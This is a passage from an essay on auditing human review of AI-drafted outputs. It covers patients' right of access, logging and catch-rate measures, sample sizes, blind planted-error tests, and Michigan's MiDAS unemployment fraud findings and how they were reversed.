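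Better data would not resolve the disagreement about values. Even if researchers proved that a three-day hold with a reliable phone call made patients better off on average, some people would still object that a hospital should not withhold a competent adult's diagnosis for her own good. Others believe that a doctor has a duty not to let a patient learn of a cancer alone, even if the patient would recover from the shock. The formula cannot resolve this disagreement because it treats one patient's distress and another's waiting as interchangeable, and it includes no harm from withholding a patient's own information beyond the wait. Someone could add that harm to D, but the two sides would then disagree about how large it should be.

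Asking patients whether they want a hold removes much of this conflict, because a requested hold does not override their wishes. Most patients have not been asked, and for them immediate release seems the better default. A hold imposed without asking needs evidence that it helps, and few clinics can show how many patients they reach before the hold ends.

### Whether the right of access covers unchecked AI text

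A patient's right to see their record immediately does not clearly cover text that no human has checked. But access cannot depend on human review, because patients can already see blood results that only software has approved. For those results, unlike most AI text, the laboratory has tested the software's rules and has some idea how often they fail.

In US law, a patient's right to see information depends mainly on how that information is used. Under ONC's guidance, even an unsigned draft can be covered once a provider acts on it. In *The Patterns That Every AI/ML Platform Missed*, a Journal of AHIMA article from about 2022, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano applied the same reasoning to software that advises doctors. She argued that any output that guides a patient's care belongs in the record, where the patient can inspect it and correct mistakes, and called for explicit federal guidance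 to confirm this.

Her argument is strong for output that a doctor has relied on. If an AI summary wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor chooses a different antibiotic because of it, the patient may be the only person who can spot the error. The argument is much weaker for output that nobody has used. HHS notes that quality control records may fall outside the right of access. The pneumothorax flags that Northwestern's software wrote to a database, without alerting anyone, look more like those records than like a report. A hospital that waits a few hours for a radiologist to read an AI draft is also not concealing a diagnosis, because until a clinician reads the draft, the hospital doesn't know what it says.

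According to HHS, a provider that receives a request for records does not have to create explanatory material that doesn't already exist. A hospital can therefore release a scan report at once and wait to generate an AI explanation for the patient until a clinician is free to check it. This also means that the patient's right of access doesn't justify sending unreviewed explanations, and a hospital that chooses to send them should know how often they are wrong.

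## How to audit a review step

An operator that wants to know how often its outputs are wrong, and whether its reviewers catch the errors, first needs a history of each output. The log should show when:

- the software generated the draft;
- a human first opened it;
- anyone edited it;
- somebody approved it;
- the system released it;
- the affected person first saw it.

The review record should include the names of the people involved, the model version, and the unedited draft. Without the draft, nobody can tell later whether the software or the reviewer introduced a mistake. The operator also needs the version to avoid averaging the error rates of two quite different models.

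Suppose software drafts an explanation of a scan at 2:02 p.m. A nurse opens it at 2:20 and approves it six seconds later, and the patient reads it at 2:31. The next morning, a doctor notices that it calls a suspicious nodule harmless and sends a correction, which the patient opens at 6:40 that evening. By then, the patient has had the wrong explanation for 28 hours and nine minutes. If the log held only the final text and the approval, the hospital would know that a nurse had approved the explanation, but not that she had done so after six seconds, which is hardly long enough to read it.

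### What the log can measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share seen first by the affected person | Outputs the person opened before the reviewer did, divided by all released outputs | Outputs that nobody opened |
| Exposure time | From the person's first view of a wrong output to their first view of the correction | Errors that nobody corrects, which have no end time |
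| Edit rate | Drafts the reviewer changed, divided by all drafts the reviewer approved | Changes of style |
| Time before approval | From opening the draft to approving it | Drafts left open on an unattended screen |
| Catch rate | Wrong outputs the reviewer corrected or stopped, divided by all wrong outputs the reviewer received | Errors that nobody ever finds |

A hospital should compare when the patient first saw the output with when any reviewer opened it and, separately, with when the patient's own clinician did. Otherwise it will confuse output that nobody had checked with output that the patient's own clinician hadn't seen. For a suspended account or a stopped benefit, exposure begins when the decision is released, whether or not the person has noticed.

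According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers who study AI-drafted replies to patients commonly report edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final message. It is a poor guide to safety, because changing "10 mg" to "1 mg" counts as one deletion and adding "Kind regards" counts as a dozen insertions. Approval times are more useful, but mainly when they are short, because even a time long enough for reading is only weak evidence that somebody read the text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 72 seconds for a 300-word explanation, so a six-second approval is strong evidence that nobody read it.

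The catch rate matters most for deciding whether to hold outputs. It can't be calculated from the log alone, because the log doesn't record which outputs were wrong, so an expert has to grade both the unedited drafts and the final versions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a comparison in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught only a third of the faulty drafts. Mangled dictation is probably easier to spot than plausible bad advice, so an operator can't rely on a catch rate from a different task.

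### How much a sample can show

Serious errors are usually rare, so a small sample may contain none even if the system makes them regularly. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n. If the sample contains no errors, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the error rate at the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

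If reviewers check 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. A group of medicines can leave Utah's phase one after 250 prescriptions. At 1.2%, a service that issued 10,000 renewals a year would make 120 serious errors a year.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 50 of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the limit for blood thinners would be 6%.

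The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. If an auditor spots a fraction *a* of the errors in the sample, the limit rises to 3/(*a* × *n*). For example, an auditor who spots a third of the errors could find none in 250 cases even if the true rate were 3.6%.

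An auditor can also calculate beforehand whether a sample is big enough. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* did this for 1,248 stored animal samples from Thailand. If a share d of the animals is infected, the chance of at least one positive test among n samples is 1 − (1 − d)^n, which comes to 99.8% when d is 0.5%. If 0.5% of AI outputs contain errors, a sample of 250 has only a 71% chance of including one, so more than a quarter of such audits would find nothing. A 95% chance of finding at least one error takes about 600 outputs, or 1,800 if the auditor spots only a third of the errors.

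Sampling also takes time to reveal a problem, and people receive harmful outputs in the meantime. If auditors check 10% of releases and never miss a harmful output among those they check, the first one they catch is, on average, the tenth to occur. If 0.5% of releases are harmful, that takes about 2,000 releases. In general, if a share p of releases are harmful, and auditors check a share s of releases and catch a share a of the harmful ones they check, the first catch takes an average of 1/(s × a) harmful outputs, or 1/(s × a × p) releases.

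| Share of releases checked | Share of errors the auditor spots | Harmful outputs up to the first catch | Releases, if 0.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 10 | 2,000 |
| 10% | Half | 20 | 4,000 |
| 10% | A third | 30 | 6,000 |
| 5% | All | 20 | 4,000 |
| 5% | A third | 60 | 12,000 |

These are averages, and the delay can be much longer. Auditors who check 10% of releases and recognize every harmful output they check still have about a 5% chance of missing the first 28 harmful outputs.

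Auditors can shorten the delay without doing more work if they know where errors are likely. Suppose a service releases 10,000 outputs a month, of which 9,000 are low-risk with an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 are high-risk with an error rate of 2%. An auditor who checks 10% of each group, or 1,000 outputs in total, would find about three of the 29 errors on average. If 550 of those checks went to the high-risk group instead, the auditor would find about 11.

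The auditor then has to correct for the uneven sampling by dividing the errors found in each group by the share of that group checked. With this correction, 11 errors in 1,000 checks means an error rate of 0.29%, not 1.1%. Vets face the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of a disease, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that allow for imperfect tests and heavier sampling of high-risk animals. The low-risk group still needs some checks, because whoever classified it as low-risk may have been wrong.

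### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does laboratory work for the city's police, has planted whole cases since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff in a separate quality division might label blood of a known alcohol level with an invented driver's name and licence number, then submit it through the police property room like any other evidence. Analysts completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests.

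The secrecy matters because people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may inflate accuracy for this reason. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones.

A planted error must not harm anyone if the reviewer misses it. The Houston centre limits its fake fingerprint cases to burglaries and other offences for which examiners search only a local database, so the invented suspects never enter state or federal records. A hospital could plant errors in the records of fictitious patients, or have its software stop a test draft from being released even if the reviewer approves it.

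If reviewers caught 28 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. The test should also include error-free drafts, because a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error but be useless. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes the usual way to score airport screeners, which counts false alarms as well as hits and misses.

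Planting errors can also change how well people review. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a serious problem for anyone checking software that is usually right. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. They found more Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known answers and told them afterwards whether a T had been present. Further experiments suggested the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones.

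Searching for letters is much simpler than checking a medical explanation, but the result suggests that the number of planted errors should depend on their purpose. An auditor measuring the everyday catch rate should plant few, so that reviewers don't start to expect them. A manager who wants reviewers to stay alert should plant many that resemble the software's real mistakes. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

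A blind second reading can measure a reviewer's catch rate without planted errors. In the Houston firearms section, the second examiner in a blind verification cannot see the first one's notes or conclusions, and the two compare results only after a manager has reviewed both. In an audit of AI draft review, the second reader should see the original scan or record but not the draft or the reviewer's edits. If the second reading reveals 20 errors in a set of drafts, and the reviewer had corrected 15 of them, the reviewer's estimated catch rate is about 75%. The true rate is probably lower, since both people are likely to miss the same subtle errors.

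To find out whether AI drafts make the final output better or worse, an operator can withhold them from a random selection of cases and have experts grade all the finished work without knowing which cases had a draft. This is the strongest design, but it would take about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%. Northwestern's hospitals take that many X-rays in about four days, but the experts would have to reread all 4,600.

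Agreement between the reviewer and the AI is much easier to collect, but it is weak evidence if the reviewer saw the AI's answer first. A wrong suggestion can mislead even an expert, as the automation bias experiments showed. Careless review also raises the agreement rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 of the errors and changes nothing else agrees with the AI 91% of the time, while one who catches only ten agrees 99% of the time.

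### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Its decisions took effect before anyone had reviewed most of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes the process:

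1. The software compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, online or by post.
3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some answers led to the same finding even if the claimant also denied giving false information intentionally.
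4. The software demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency took the money from tax refunds and then from wages.

One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. According to the University of Michigan (2024), many of the people who sued had lost their homes to foreclosure because of the system's errors.

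Many accusations came from averaging wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks, including the nine for which they truthfully reported no earnings.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

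| | Decided by the software alone | Started by the software, then referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |

The agency reversed about 70% of decisions across both groups. The better-known figure of 93%, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, so 85% is the better estimate for decisions made by software alone.

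A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency found that most of those cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), its interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to wage averaging, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages. Employers often didn't, so some of the accusations dropped for lack of evidence may have been true.

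Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so we can't conclude that investigators halved the error rate. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff-involved cases as ones that also included contact with the claimant. People who could be reached may have differed from people who never saw the questionnaire and were found to have committed fraud only because they didn't respond.

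Among the referred cases, about 9,900 findings were wrong and 12,650 stood, which gives the 44% error rate. This rate is not the share of errors that investigators missed, because the review covered only people whom the agency had penalised and left out every accusation that an investigator had rejected. Suppose investigators never rejected a sound accusation. The published figures are then compatible with investigators catching none of the errors or 86% of them. If 44% of the accusations they received were wrong, they caught none. If 85% were wrong, as in the cases the software decided alone, they must have received about 84,300 accusations and rejected 61,700 of the 71,700 wrong ones.

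The figures do show that findings could be wrong even when an investigator was involved, and the court record helps explain why. Staff who decided cases used the same decision rules as the software, so both treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, and that a manager approve any decision that differed from it. Disagreeing with the software would therefore have taken longer than agreeing with it.

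MiDAS kept a log of who moved each case from one stage to the next, with the word "batch" beside a stage if the software had done it and an employee's name if a person had. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another claimant. But the log showed "batch" beside the stages that decided and closed her case, which took a few seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. This is good evidence that no human reviewed the decision. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appeared beside all but one of the entries. Yet her finding also followed from an unanswered questionnaire, which the agency had sent to an address where she says she no longer lived. Her log shows that employees handled the case, but not that they questioned the accusation.

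### Who audits and when to stop

An independent auditor needs to be free to choose the standard for judging whether a decision is correct. MiDAS applied the agency's decision rules faithfully, so an auditor who checked 250 cases against those rules might have found no errors and concluded, by the rule of three, that the error rate was below about 1.2%. If the auditor had instead checked whether each person meant to deceive the state, about 17 of the first 20 findings made by software alone would have turned out to be wrong.

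An audit also requires some distance from the people who run the system. Houston's quality division is separate from the laboratories it tests and reports directly to senior management. In Michigan, a lawyer who led the policy unit testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice was not followed. The district court's later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* recounts that the director finally switched off the automatic decisions because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. When a federal official then told her that an automated system may not decide fraud cases, she disputed it.

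An auditor needs something to compare the software with. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation as Due Process* that agencies need clear benchmarks to tell whether a human or an automated system is more likely to wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. Michigan had no such benchmark, and its later review could not provide one because the two groups of cases differed.

An operator should decide in advance what result will make it stop using the system, since bad news about a system that saves money is easy to explain away. Michigan's director recalled only "a hiccup here or there". The software needs a rule, as airport screeners have. Becker and colleagues explain that a screener whose monthly score on the projected weapons falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

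For example, an operator that tolerates serious errors in 0.5% of outputs could check 300 at random each month and return to review before release if it finds five or more. At the tolerated rate, it would find that many in about 2% of months, which gives about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the rate rose to 2%, it would have a 71% chance of finding five or more in any given month. An operator that finds the risk of false alarms too high can check more outputs, but it should not raise the limit after seeing the results. The count should start again after each change of model, because earlier results describe a different system.

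### Telling the people already affected

Stopping the software doesn't help people who have already received a wrong output. A sampling audit identifies only a few of them, so once auditors understand an error, the operator has to search the log for every released output that the same version or rule could have affected. Waiting for complaints would miss many people, for the same reason that appeals are a poor measure of wrongly removed posts.

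The operator then has to reach them. In October 2016, the Michigan agency mailed Mendyk a notice that it had reconsidered her case. The letter came back as undeliverable, like several others the agency had sent her since 2014. Over roughly the same period, the agency had collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. (She accepted that she had misreported her earnings, but said it was a mistake.) The agency could presumably have asked the employer deducting money from her wages for her current address.

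Online notices can fail too. Cahoo had chosen to receive alerts by email, but she admitted deleting some and not reading letters in her online account, because she was no longer claiming benefits. A correction should say in its first line that the earlier decision was wrong, and the operator should try another channel if the person does not open it. The correction should also explain what the error was, because otherwise the person cannot check whether the correction is complete or whether the agency still owes them a refund. A 2016 state audit found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).
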